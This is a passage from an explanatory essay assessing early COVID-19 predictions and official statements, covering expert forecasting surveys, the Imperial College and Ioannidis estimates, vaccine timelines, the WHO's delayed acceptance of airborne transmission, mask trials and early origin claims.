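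This is evidence of overconfidence, but it is weaker than a sample of 140 experts might suggest, because there were only four outcomes and one unexpectedly severe winter could make nearly everybody's ranges wrong at once. Participants also gave their best guess first, which may have narrowed their ranges, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just written down. Still, the result is consistent with earlier research. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lin and Bier of 27 studies in which professionals gave 90% ranges on questions in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the truth.

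The experts were also not necessarily those who knew the most about the new virus. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* quotes Recchia as saying that many of the people approached for comments or predictions have relevant expertise, "but not necessarily the most relevant." We can't tell from the survey how well the government's own advisers would have done.

### Forty-one American disease modellers

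*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes an American project with a more specialised group. The researchers surveyed experts in modelling infectious disease every week for 13 weeks, from February to May 2020. Forty-one experts contributed, usually 15 to 22 at a time. For many questions, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest value. The researchers turned these into a triangular probability curve, which rises from zero at the smallest value to a peak at the most likely one and falls to zero at the largest. They then averaged the experts' curves with equal weight.

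In five of the surveys, experts estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. The pooled medians were between about 150,000 and just over 250,000, below the 336,802 deaths counted by the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort to collect state figures. All five pooled ranges contained that count, but they were very wide. The March 16 range began at 6,000, and the March 30 range extended to 1.7 million.

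All five successful ranges concerned the same number, so they amount to little more than one test. The probability that the modellers gave to a disaster is better evidence of insight. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their pooled forecast put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. Two weeks later, the federal government was using a computational model that predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

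McAndrew and Reich graded forecasts with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln *p*(outcome)

A forecaster who was certain of the right answer scores 0, the maximum. A probability of 50% on the right answer scores −0.69, 10% scores −2.30 and 1% scores −4.61. A forecaster who gave the right answer no chance scores minus infinity.

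Under the logarithmic scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. Stating 90% gives 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or −0.76. The exaggeration raises the score a little if the event happens but lowers it much more if it doesn't.

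It also heavily penalizes ranges that are too narrow. In the survey of March 16–17, 18 modellers predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by March 29. The count was 139,061. Using a published chart, Recchia and colleagues found that this was higher than 15 of the 18 had thought possible. With triangular curves, each of those 15 would score minus infinity. The pooled forecast, which averaged all 18 curves, would still have a finite score because the other three modellers gave the outcome some chance.

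Pooling experts' forecasts widens the range because it adds their disagreement to their individual uncertainty. If one expert expects between 50,000 and 150,000 deaths and another expects between 300,000 and 700,000, their pooled forecast covers both ranges. In general, the variance of an equally weighted pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. If each expert is overconfident but their estimates differ, the pooled forecast can therefore be about as uncertain as it should be.

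A pool that averages experts' probabilities never does worse than its members do on average, under either the log score or squared error. If two experts give probabilities of 40% and 10% to the outcome that occurs, their log scores are −0.92 and −2.30, which average −1.61. The pool gives that outcome 25% and scores −1.39. McAndrew and Reich's pool was in the better half of forecasts on 36 of 44 questions but was seldom the best. Giving more weight to experts who had done well earlier helped little, because they did not keep doing well.

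The surveys do not show that American modellers were better calibrated than the British experts, because McAndrew and Reich checked pooled ranges, whereas Recchia and colleagues checked individual ones. McAndrew and Reich also compared each modeller with an imaginary "unskilled" forecaster who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values any expert had given. The median modeller beat this benchmark on year-end deaths in all five surveys, but did worse than it on the next week's cases in each of the first five.

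### A week ahead

Rapid growth made even one-week forecasts difficult. American case counts quadrupled between March 22 and March 29, so a forecaster who expected them to double that week would have been 50% too low. The pooled median forecast was on average 51% below the count in the first four surveys, but the average difference was only 2.5% in the next nine.

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that second figure, so it shows that the modellers had stopped erring in one direction, but not that each forecast was close. The later group includes the survey of March 16–17, whose 80% range for March 22 had an upper end of about 24,000, well below the actual count of 33,404. Some of the other forecasts in the group must therefore have been too high.

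McAndrew and Reich point out that accuracy improved after March 9, when they began sending experts feedback on their earlier forecasts. The feedback may well have helped, but forecasting also became easier as growth slowed in April. Projecting the previous week's trend produces smaller errors when the trend is nearly flat.

All thirteen pooled 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the count. McAndrew and Reich take this as a sign that the ranges were perhaps too wide. The evidence is weak, because thirteen perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would all contain the count about a quarter of the time if the weeks were independent.

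The modellers did much worse at estimating undetected infections. Between early March and late April, their pooled medians implied that health authorities had confirmed between 6% and 16% of American infections. Three of four reconstructions from 2021 found many more infections, and some suggested that the confirmed share was as low as 0.1% in the early weeks. Computational models at the time produced similar estimates to the modellers'. The modellers may have relied on those models, in which case averaging their answers could not remove the error.

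Forecasters without medical training could also do well if they had practice. In early May, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median forecast of 197,000 American deaths for 2020, with an 80% range of 120,000 to 460,000. The modellers' median of 256,000 was closer to the outcome. Both groups' ranges contained the outcome, but the modellers' range, from 118,000 to 1.2 million, was three times as wide.

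Computational models remained overconfident even with more data. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 models that forecast weekly deaths in American states in 2021. Most did worse than a baseline that repeated the last observed week's number, and many gave ranges too narrow to include the actual number of deaths. Combined forecasts again did well.

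### Two arguments from March 2020

The surveys received much less attention than two other documents. On March 16, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London released a modelling study that informed British and American policy. On March 17, John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for criticizing weak medical research, warned in the health publication *STAT* that governments were acting without reliable data.

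In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States, placed them in households, schools and workplaces, and let the virus pass between those who met. They assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others when nobody was immune, and that 0.9% of infections in Britain would be fatal, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. They then compared three courses of action.

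In the first scenario, neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the virus, and it infected 81% of people and killed about 510,000 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

The second, called mitigation, slowed the epidemic without stopping it. People with symptoms isolated, their households stayed at home and people over 70 reduced their contacts for several months. This roughly halved the projected deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1–1.2 million in the United States, but patients would still have needed at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide.

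The third, suppression, aimed to shrink the epidemic by reducing the number of people each infected person infected to below one, on average. It added distancing for the whole population, which the government would turn on and off based on the number of patients in intensive care. If schools and universities also closed in those periods, the model projected between 8,700 and 39,000 British deaths over two years, depending on how early the government acted. If they stayed open, it projected 85,000 to 98,000.

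Ioannidis (2020), in *A fiasco in the making?*, argued that any estimate of the fatality rate was guesswork because nobody knew whether countries were undercounting infections by a factor of three or 300. He called the official 3.4% fatality rate from the World Health Organization (WHO) meaningless because it divided deaths by confirmed cases, and doctors mostly tested the very ill.

For a better estimate, he turned to the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship that Japan had quarantined in February and on which nearly everyone was tested. Seven of about 700 infected people had died, or 1%, but most passengers were elderly. After adjusting for age, he calculated a death rate of 0.125% for the United States. He considered anything from 0.05% to 1% reasonable because there were so few deaths and tourists differ from other people. He wrote that if the rate was 0.3% and 1% of Americans caught the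 virus, about 10,000 would die, which might go unnoticed in an ordinary flu season.

| Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson: 0.9% of British infections would be fatal | 1.2–1.6% before vaccines | Somewhat too low |
| Ferguson: 510,000 British deaths with no response | People and governments responded | Unscored |
| Ferguson: 250,000 British deaths under mitigation | Britain adopted stricter measures | Unscored |
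| Ferguson: infections would rebound once restrictions eased | A second wave began in the autumn of 2020 | Held |
| Ioannidis: counts of infections were unreliable | Later reconstructions found far more infections | Held |
| Ioannidis: the 3.4% rate greatly overstated the risk | Later estimates are well below it in every country | Held |
| Ioannidis: the American rate was between 0.05% and 1% | 1.28% in April 2020, 0.75% by January 2021 | Partly held |
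| Ioannidis: 10,000 deaths if 1% of Americans caught it | Far more than 1% caught it | Unscored |

The fatality rates in the table come from *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), a study that matched thousands of antibody surveys with estimates of total COVID-19 deaths. A single worldwide figure is of limited use, since the estimated risk of dying from an infection was 0.06% at age 30, 1% at 60 and 20% at 90, and national rates differed by a factor of more than 30, mostly because their populations differed in age. The British estimate for April 2020 is 1.57%, with a plausible range of about 1.2% to 2.5%, so Ferguson and colleagues' range was only slightly too low.

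Ioannidis's range nearly contained the American rates, but it ran from milder than seasonal flu to about as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Planners needed to know which end was more likely, and most of his examples used the lower one. Another analysis of the same ship's outbreak, reported in Science News' *Cruise ship outbreak helps pin down how deadly the new coronavirus is*, put the rate in China at about 0.5%, four times his central figure for the United States. He had warned that more passengers might die, and the ship's death toll eventually about doubled.

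In October 2020, Ioannidis reported a median infection fatality rate of 0.27% across 51 locations worldwide (*Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, 2020). That is close to the 0.3% he had assumed in March and to the later study's median of 0.31% across countries for January 2021. But his March figure was for the United States, where the later estimates are two to four times as high.

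The 10,000 deaths became the best-known number in the essay. Two years later Science-Based Medicine used it in the headline of *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths*, an article that also quoted the surrounding conditions. Ioannidis had written "if", so the number was not strictly a forecast, but it was a poor illustration. American deaths passed 10,000 on April 6, less than three weeks after he published, and he did not justify the assumption that only 1% of people would catch a virus to which almost nobody was immune. He also asked whether a rise from 68 deaths to 680,000 was realistic or "bad science fiction". This was a question and not a forecast, but the American toll eventually exceeded 1.1 million, according to *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023).

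Ioannidis mainly recommended testing random samples of the population repeatedly. Researchers did this on a large scale, and the fatality rates that count against his guess come from such surveys.

Readers of *Report 9* also missed some of its better predictions. In *Revisiting March 2020*, written for Conversable Economist in November 2020, the economist Timothy Taylor notes that many commentators dismissed the 510,000 deaths as unrealistic but accepted the shape of the report's graph, which showed a single rise and fall within a few months. For example, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, compared the pandemic to a giant snowstorm. But that graph applied only if nobody acted to slow the virus. Under the suppression policy, Ferguson and colleagues projected repeated waves into late 2021, with distancing in force most of the time. The exact timing depended on policy, but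 they were right that a successful first lockdown would not end the epidemic.

### When a vaccine would arrive

Experts underestimated deaths but were too pessimistic about vaccines. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that a vaccine was at least 12 to 18 months away. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) gave the same range as the experts' estimate for a fast-tracked vaccine. On May 12, US infectious-disease official Anthony Fauci was cautiously optimistic that an effective vaccine would exist within one or two years, according to a timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, a 2020 international survey, 23% of respondents thought that no vaccine would ever be useful against the disease.

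Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine was about 90% effective, and Britain began vaccinating the public on December 8, less than nine months after *Report 9*. Ferguson and colleagues were closer with a second estimate, that obtaining enough vaccine for the whole population could take 18 months or more. Britain had offered every adult a first dose after 16 months.

In June and July 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists when the general public in the United States or Canada would be able to get a COVID-19 vaccine (*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, 2022). The median answer was September or October 2021. American laypeople said August and Canadian laypeople said September. Vaccines reached the general public in late spring 2021, so the specialists were several months too late and laypeople were slightly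 closer. News reports at the time mentioned early 2021, which was closer than either.

Laypeople's answers about vaccines varied enormously, and 54% fell outside the limits that the median specialist thought plausible, so they are not good evidence that laypeople knew more than specialists. Laypeople also put the chance that the first large trial would fail at 55%, compared with the specialists' 40%. The trial succeeded, which slightly favours the specialists.

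The pessimism about how soon a vaccine would arrive was reasonable, since the fastest previous vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Governments shortened the process by paying companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished. High infection rates in the autumn of 2020 also shortened the trials, which could end only when enough participants had fallen ill to compare the vaccine and placebo groups.

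### Forecasts that nobody can score

Changes in policy and behaviour do not excuse every failed forecast. Recchia and colleagues asked how many people would die, so participants had to predict the lockdowns, the public's response and the effect of both. McAndrew and Reich's question about American deaths required the same kind of prediction. These answers can fairly be compared with the death toll, even though no forecaster could have known what governments would do in October.

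Ferguson and colleagues' estimate of 510,000 deaths is different because, like the CDC's Ebola estimate, it came with a stated condition. It assumed that people would not respond to the epidemic, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely, and they spent most of the study on what would happen if people did. There is also good evidence that policy changed. According to Conversable Economist, President Trump told Americans on March 11 that the risk to most of them was very low, but five days later his administration advised them to avoid restaurants and gatherings of more than ten people.

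The scenario's assumptions can still be examined separately. If 81% of Britain's 67 million people had caught the virus and 1.18% of those infected had died, the toll would have been about 640,000. The assumed fatality rate therefore did not inflate the estimate. The assumed share of people infected remains untested, and it was probably too high for any real country, because frightened people stay at home without being ordered to.

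The suppression scenarios are also hard to score. Britain had more than 150,000 COVID-19 deaths in the two years after the study, well above the model's figures for suppression under its central assumptions. But Britain did not follow the modelled rules for closing and reopening, more contagious variants appeared from late 2020, and vaccines became available.

Forecasters can make conditional forecasts easier to check by giving one number for each possible policy. McAndrew and Reich tried this in the spring of 2020, when three American states were deciding whether to reopen. For Texas, the pooled forecast for mid-June was 1,358 new cases a day if the state continued to loosen restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas continued to loosen them, and the first forecast was 23% too low. The second forecast cannot be scored because its condition was not met, so the predicted effect of loosening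 restrictions, which a governor would have wanted to know, cannot be scored either.

Scoring a conditional forecast requires deciding which condition came true. For Georgia, the modellers expected about 1,044 cases a day by mid-May if the state loosened restrictions and 487 if it did not. McAndrew and Reich counted Georgia as not having loosened them because it extended its stay-at-home order for vulnerable residents. By that judgment, the forecast of 487 applies, and it was 18% too low. But Georgia had let gyms and restaurants reopen in late April, and it let the order lapse for everyone else. If that counts as loosening, the forecast of 1,044 applies, and it was 75% too high.

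## Early statements on how COVID-19 spreads and where it came from

Health authorities had to tell people how to avoid catching COVID-19, and their advice depended on how they thought the virus spread from one person to another. The World Health Organization gave a confident answer in March 2020 and did not clearly replace it until December 2021.

### Droplets and aerosols

When people breathe, talk or cough, they release particles of fluid that range from less than a thousandth of a millimetre to more than a millimetre across. The largest, usually called droplets, fall after a short distance and can infect people by landing in their eyes, nose or mouth. Smaller ones, called aerosols, float, and other people can inhale them.

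In 2020 the WHO put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Jimenez, Marr and colleagues put it at about 100 micrometres in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022). A 100-micrometre particle has 8,000 times the volume of a 5-micrometre one, so the error was large. The WHO was classing many particles as droplets even though they stay in the air long enough for people to breathe them in.

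The two theories imply different precautions. If droplets spread the virus, people should stay a metre or two apart, wash their hands, clean surfaces and put up plastic screens. Hospital staff need high-grade protection only for procedures thought to produce aerosols, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. If aerosols spread it, people should also open windows, filter the air, spend less time indoors and wear masks in shared rooms even when far apart. Staff who care for coughing patients need respirators, which filter out small particles and, unlike ordinary medical masks, seal against the face.

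The droplet and aerosol theories both predict that most infections will happen at close range, because exhaled aerosols are most concentrated near the mouth and thin out as they mix with room air. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of infections would happen at close range if droplets were responsible and 80% if aerosols were. Each close-range infection then multiplies the odds in favour of droplets by 95/80, or about 1.2. Each infection at a distance multiplies them by 5/20, or a quarter, so it takes about eight close-range infections to balance a distant one. Investigators who saw mostly close-range infections therefore had much weaker evidence for droplets than they thought.

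### From "NOT airborne" to "airborne"

On February 7, 2020, Junji Cao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Australia, that he feared people were overlooking airborne spread. In *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission* (2023), Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues recount that two leading journals rejected a commentary by Morawska and Cao. One editor replied on April 1 that authorities and scientists already acknowledged the possibility of airborne spread.

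Four days earlier, on March 28, the WHO had posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." The accompanying image, reproduced in the WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020), said the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air. It also warned that people within a metre of a patient could catch the virus by breathing it in, which the WHO now calls airborne transmission. The WHO's director-general had called the virus airborne at a press conference on February 11, but corrected himself minutes later, saying he had used "the military word" and meant droplets or respiratory transmission. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) traces the phrase to the WHO's work on biological weapons.

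WHO's *Fact Check*, a release of the same image, called the claim that COVID-19 was airborne "INCORRECT" and described it as a message spreading on social media. Some scientists objected immediately. Donald Milton, who studies airborne infection at the University of Maryland, thought it was far too early to know and said of the WHO, "I don't think they know," according to NPR's *WHO Reviews 'Current' Evidence On Coronavirus Transmission Through Air*.

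The WHO set out its evidence the next day in *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. Two hospital studies had found none of the virus's genetic material in air samples. A laboratory had detected the virus in aerosols after three hours, but had made them with a powerful machine that did not reproduce a human cough. These were fair reasons to doubt that anyone had proved airborne spread, but they did not rule it out. In the same document, the WHO noted that the American and European disease-control agencies already recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients.

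Morawska assembled 36 experts in fields from virology to building engineering, and on April 1 she emailed their petition to the WHO. A member of its emergencies programme phoned within an hour, and the group spoke with WHO staff and outside advisers on April 3. Morawska and colleagues remember the discussion as uncomfortable and felt the other side was trying to undermine them. In its written reply on April 16, the WHO described airborne transmission as "predominantly opportunistic" and mainly limited to aerosol-producing medical procedures.

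The group then rewrote the petition as an open letter, which two more journals rejected. In June, a reviewer argued that falling cases in many countries that took no measures against airborne spread gave "reasonable assurance" that droplets and contact were responsible. But lockdowns, summer weather and distancing would reduce infections under either theory. The letter appeared on July 6 with the support of more than 200 scientists.

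Morawska and colleagues overstate the WHO's shift when they write that it accepted airborne transmission the next day. According to KPBS (2020), Benedetta Allegranzi, the WHO's technical lead on infection control, said only that airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated places "cannot be ruled out" and that the evidence was not definitive. Two days later, in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), the WHO wrote that nobody had demonstrated transmission through the aerosols people produce by breathing and talking. It accepted that aerosols might be involved in outbreaks in choirs, restaurants and fitness classes, but thought droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain these outbreaks.

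The WHO and CDC changed their positions gradually. By March 2021 the WHO was publishing detailed advice on ventilation, which does little against droplets that fall immediately. On April 30, 2021, it acknowledged that aerosols were important but avoided the word "airborne". The CDC made a similar change a week later. It had posted such a statement in September 2020 but withdrew it after three days. According to Jimenez and colleagues, neither organisation drew much attention to its new wording. The WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), a question-and-answer page updated on December 23, 2021, finally described both "short-range airborne transmission" and "long-range airborne transmission".

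Specialists still used the word "airborne" in different ways, so the WHO convened engineers, physicists and doctors, including Morawska, to agree on terms. Their *Global technical consultation report* (2024) no longer separates droplets from aerosols by a fixed size. "Airborne transmission" now means that people inhale infectious particles, at any distance, and "direct deposition" means that the particles land on the mouth, nose or eyes.

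The experts did not agree on what hospitals should do and left the question open, partly out of concern for fairness between rich and poor countries. If people inhale the virus at close range, a cautious hospital would give respirators to everyone at risk, which many countries can't afford. According to CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology*, Joe Vipond, a Canadian emergency doctor, welcomed the new definitions but objected that fairness should mean excellent protection for everyone.

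The WHO's statement of March 28 was wrong according to this later consensus. The statement's narrower claim that the virus spreads mainly between people close to each other has held up. The shares of close-range infections that come from inhalation and from droplets are much harder to measure.

### Why the change took so long

Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island. For centuries doctors had blamed bad air for diseases such as cholera and malaria, which turned out to spread through water and mosquitoes. In a 1910 book, Chapin argued that most common infections pass between people through contact or spray at close range. He knew that germs could float in the air, but he saw little evidence that they spread disease that way, and concluded that doctors could discard the idea. He also had a practical motive, because he had found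 that people would not take care to avoid contact while they believed the air was full of infection.

Chapin's successors took close-range infection as proof that droplets spread disease. Alexander Langmuir, later the CDC's chief epidemiologist, reported an American military study that reduced crowding in barracks. The researchers reasoned that if disease fell, droplets must be responsible, because extra distance would not reduce airborne spread. Disease did fall, but distance also dilutes aerosols, so the result was consistent with both droplet and airborne spread.

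The first modern proof that an important natural disease spreads through the air came in 1962. William Wells, Robert Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month caught the disease. A second group breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria, and none of them caught it. The 5-micrometre boundary probably dates from the same decade. Tuberculosis bacteria have to reach the deep lung to infect someone, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres can get there. Somebody seems to have confused that size with the size at which particles fall to the ground.

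This history explains why a mistake about particle size survived in official documents for half a century. The doctrine made the WHO's error easy to make, but other authorities gave different advice in March 2020. The American and European agencies, whose experts had learned the same doctrine, recommended stronger precautions for hospital staff. Japan's government, after tracing early clusters of cases, warned against closed, crowded places and close conversation.

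Different standards of proof probably mattered too. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that most of the WHO's advisers on infection control were hospital clinicians trained in evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials above reasoning about mechanisms. Aerosol scientists start from how particles form, drift and carry live virus. In *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, Greenhalgh argues that the advisers engaged too little with mechanistic evidence, such as the finding that singing produces many aerosols and few droplets.

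Medicine has good reasons to distrust arguments from mechanism. For example, hydroxychloroquine stopped the coronavirus in laboratory cells, but large trials found that it did not help patients. But the WHO applied this caution unevenly. In its July 2020 document, it noted that no report had directly demonstrated infection from contaminated surfaces. It still considered that route likely, because researchers had found the virus on surfaces and related viruses spread that way. For airborne spread, it gave great weight to the lack of live virus in air samples. Jimenez and colleagues add that researchers had never found live pathogens in air samples for measles or tuberculosis either, although everyone accepts that both are airborne.

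Protective equipment was also scarce in early 2020, and calling the virus airborne would have created an immediate demand for respirators. Nobody has shown that the shortage determined the WHO's wording. The American and European agencies dealt with the shortage openly by recommending respirators but accepting medical masks where supplies ran short.

Shortages also can't explain why some authorities resisted for so long. In June 2020, Quebec's public health director forbade health workers to use N95 respirators except for a few listed procedures. The province's health minister later confirmed that there were enough. In March 2021, a labour tribunal ruled for the nurses' union. Afterwards, 109 health professionals, many of them infectious disease specialists, publicly disputed the tribunal's reading of the science.

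In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (Sandman, 2022), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman emphasises institutional habits. He writes that the WHO did not want to seem alarmist again after critics had accused it of exaggerating the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, and that it found mistakes hard to admit. In 2005, his wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, drafted six guidelines for the WHO on communicating during outbreaks. Member states adopted five and rejected the one about acknowledging and apologising for errors.

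Sandman also offers the best defence of the WHO: its job is to certify what most experts accept, and in early 2020 most public health experts believed the virus spread through droplets. That would justify a cautious statement that most specialists suspected droplets, but not a flat denial of airborne spread in capital letters, which also made it more embarrassing for the WHO to change its mind later.

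The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error* reports that Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, expressed regret when she left in November 2022. She thought the organisation should have called the virus airborne much earlier, based on the evidence available. In the interview, which Medical Brief reprinted, she also said that criticism of the WHO was arguably unfair because it had recommended ventilation and masks. She added that technical departments wrote the guidelines and that her own role in a pandemic had never been defined.

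The aerosol scientists have written most of this history themselves. Morawska is an author of both main accounts, and Greenhalgh and several members of the petitioning group helped write *What were the historical reasons*. Readers can check the WHO's posts, briefs and written reply, but descriptions of the April call and of people's motives warrant more caution because they come largely from one side.

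Morawska and colleagues concede that it is also uncertain how much harm the mistake did. Keeping a metre apart reduces exposure to aerosols as well as droplets, so some advice based on droplet spread was still useful. But people who believed the virus spread through droplets had little reason to open a window. In one part of British Columbia, school officials had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them for ventilation.

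### The first advice on masks

On February 29, 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them. A month later the head of the WHO's emergencies programme, Michael Ryan, told CNN that there was "no specific evidence" that mass masking had any potential benefit.

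The CDC reversed its advice on April 3 and recommended cloth face coverings. The WHO followed on June 5, encouraging fabric masks in public places where the virus was spreading and people could not keep their distance. By then researchers had established that people could infect others before they felt ill, so advising only the sick to wear masks would miss many infectious people. Anthony Fauci, who had also advised the public against masks in March, later said that officials had worried about mask supplies for hospitals.

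Ryan's statement was more defensible than Adams's. Xiao and colleagues (2020) had combined ten randomised trials of masks against influenza outside hospitals. Their best estimate was that masks reduced confirmed infections by 22%, but the plausible range ran from a 49% reduction to a 20% increase. The trials had neither established a benefit nor ruled out a large one. Adams presented this lack of proof as a lack of effect, as Chapin had done with airborne infection.

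Some officials then overstated the case for masks. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told the US Senate that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine would. Two months later, the first large vaccine trials showed far stronger protection than any mask trial has shown.

### What trials of masks have found

Four mask trials since 2020 are especially informative. Bundgaard and colleagues (2020) ran one in Denmark, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) in Bangladesh, and Solberg and colleagues (2024) in Norway. Loeb and colleagues (2022) compared two types of mask among health workers in Canada, Israel, Pakistan and Egypt.

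| Trial | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 6,000 adults, half of whom were advised to wear surgical masks outside the home for a month | 1.8% caught COVID-19 with the advice, 2.1% without |
| Bangladesh | 600 villages, half of which received free masks and encouragement to wear them | 9.5% fewer symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests |
| Norway | About 4,600 adults, half of whom were asked to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks | 8.9% reported respiratory symptoms with masks, 12.2% without |
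| Health workers | About 1,000 staff, given either medical masks or N95 respirators | 10.5% caught COVID-19 with medical masks, 9.3% with respirators |

The Danish result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction to a 23% increase in infections. The trial measured only whether masks protect the wearer, not other people. In the Norwegian trial, participants knew whether they were wearing masks, which may have affected the symptoms they reported. The researchers found no clear effect on COVID-19 itself. The trial in health workers was too small to show whether respirators are moderately better, as the airborne theory predicts.

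The Bangladeshi trial tested mask use across whole communities. In the villages that received masks, 42% of people wore them properly, compared with 13% elsewhere. If the 9.5% reduction came only from the additional wearers, their risk fell by about a third (9.5 divided by 29). This figure is rough because masks also protect bystanders and people in those villages kept slightly further apart. Surgical masks showed a clearer benefit than cloth ones. Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) pointed out that staff knew which villages had masks and enrolled noticeably more people there, which might have produced a difference as large as the reported effect.

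In January 2023 the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated a review of mask trials for Cochrane, which is known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence. They concluded that wearing medical masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to the spread of respiratory illness. For laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19, the combined estimate was a 1% increase, with a range from a 28% reduction to a 42% increase. Jefferson went further in an interview, saying there was "just no evidence that they make any difference". Newspaper columnists reported that masks did not work.

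Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that interpretation "inaccurate and misleading" in March 2023. She said the review had asked whether programmes to promote mask wearing slow the spread of infection, and that the results were inconclusive. Critics added that only two of the trials comparing medical masks with no masks took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that many participants in the others seldom wore their masks.

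Much of the dispute over masks is about which question matters. A government deciding whether to recommend masks needs to know what happens when people follow the advice imperfectly, which trials like those in the Cochrane review address. A person with a weak immune system who plans to wear a respirator on every train journey needs to know how well it works when worn. If a mask halves the wearer's risk but the advice persuades only one person in ten to wear one, infections among the people advised fall by 5%, which most trials are too small to detect.

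Greenhalgh and colleagues (2024) reviewed laboratory, observational and trial evidence together and concluded that masks reduce infection when people wear them correctly and consistently, and that respirators work better. They also reanalysed the trials and criticised how the Cochrane review had combined them. The dispute over airborne spread carried over into the dispute over masks. Greenhalgh had criticised the WHO over airborne spread, while John Conly, who chaired the WHO's expert group on infection control, co-wrote the Cochrane review.

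Adams's claim that masks do not protect the public now looks wrong for people who wear well-fitted masks. The effect of recommending masks to the public or requiring them by law is not scored here, because researchers still disagree about its size.

### Early statements on the origin of the virus

The first identified COVID-19 patients lived in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live wild animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. On February 19, 2020, *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists who wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, led a research group that had passed American funding to the Wuhan institute. The signatories declared no competing interests, and the journal published a fuller disclosure from Daszak in June 2021.

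In March 2020, the biologist Kristian Andersen and four colleagues argued in "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine*, that the virus had not been engineered. They observed that it attaches well to human cells, but in a way that a designer relying on the computer models of the time would not have chosen. The rest of its genome did not match any virus that laboratories were known to use as a starting point. Coronaviruses from pangolins had a very similar attachment site, so evolution could produce one.

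If the virus came from a laboratory, researchers might have engineered it, changed it by growing it repeatedly in cells or animals, or caught a natural virus they had collected from bats. The article's arguments count mainly against engineering. Andersen and his colleagues also gave some reasons to doubt repeated growth, but scientists can learn almost nothing from a genome about whether a natural virus infected a villager, a market trader or a scientist. They nevertheless wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

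They were less certain in private. Andersen told Fauci on January 31 that some features of the virus potentially looked engineered, and in early February he told colleagues that a laboratory escape was very likely. He later testified to Congress that new evidence, including the pangolin viruses, had changed his mind. That explains the change between February and March. But in mid-April, a month after publication, he wrote to his co-authors that he was still not fully convinced that no laboratory culture had been involved, so he was less confident than readers of the article would have thought.

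The evidence for a natural origin has since strengthened. Worobey and colleagues (2022) found that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market, including cases in people with no known link to it. Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2024) found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some of the market samples that contained the virus. Critics reply that doctors may have looked hardest for cases near the market, and that an infected person could have brought the virus there. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or produced a record showing that the Wuhan institute had the virus before the outbreak.

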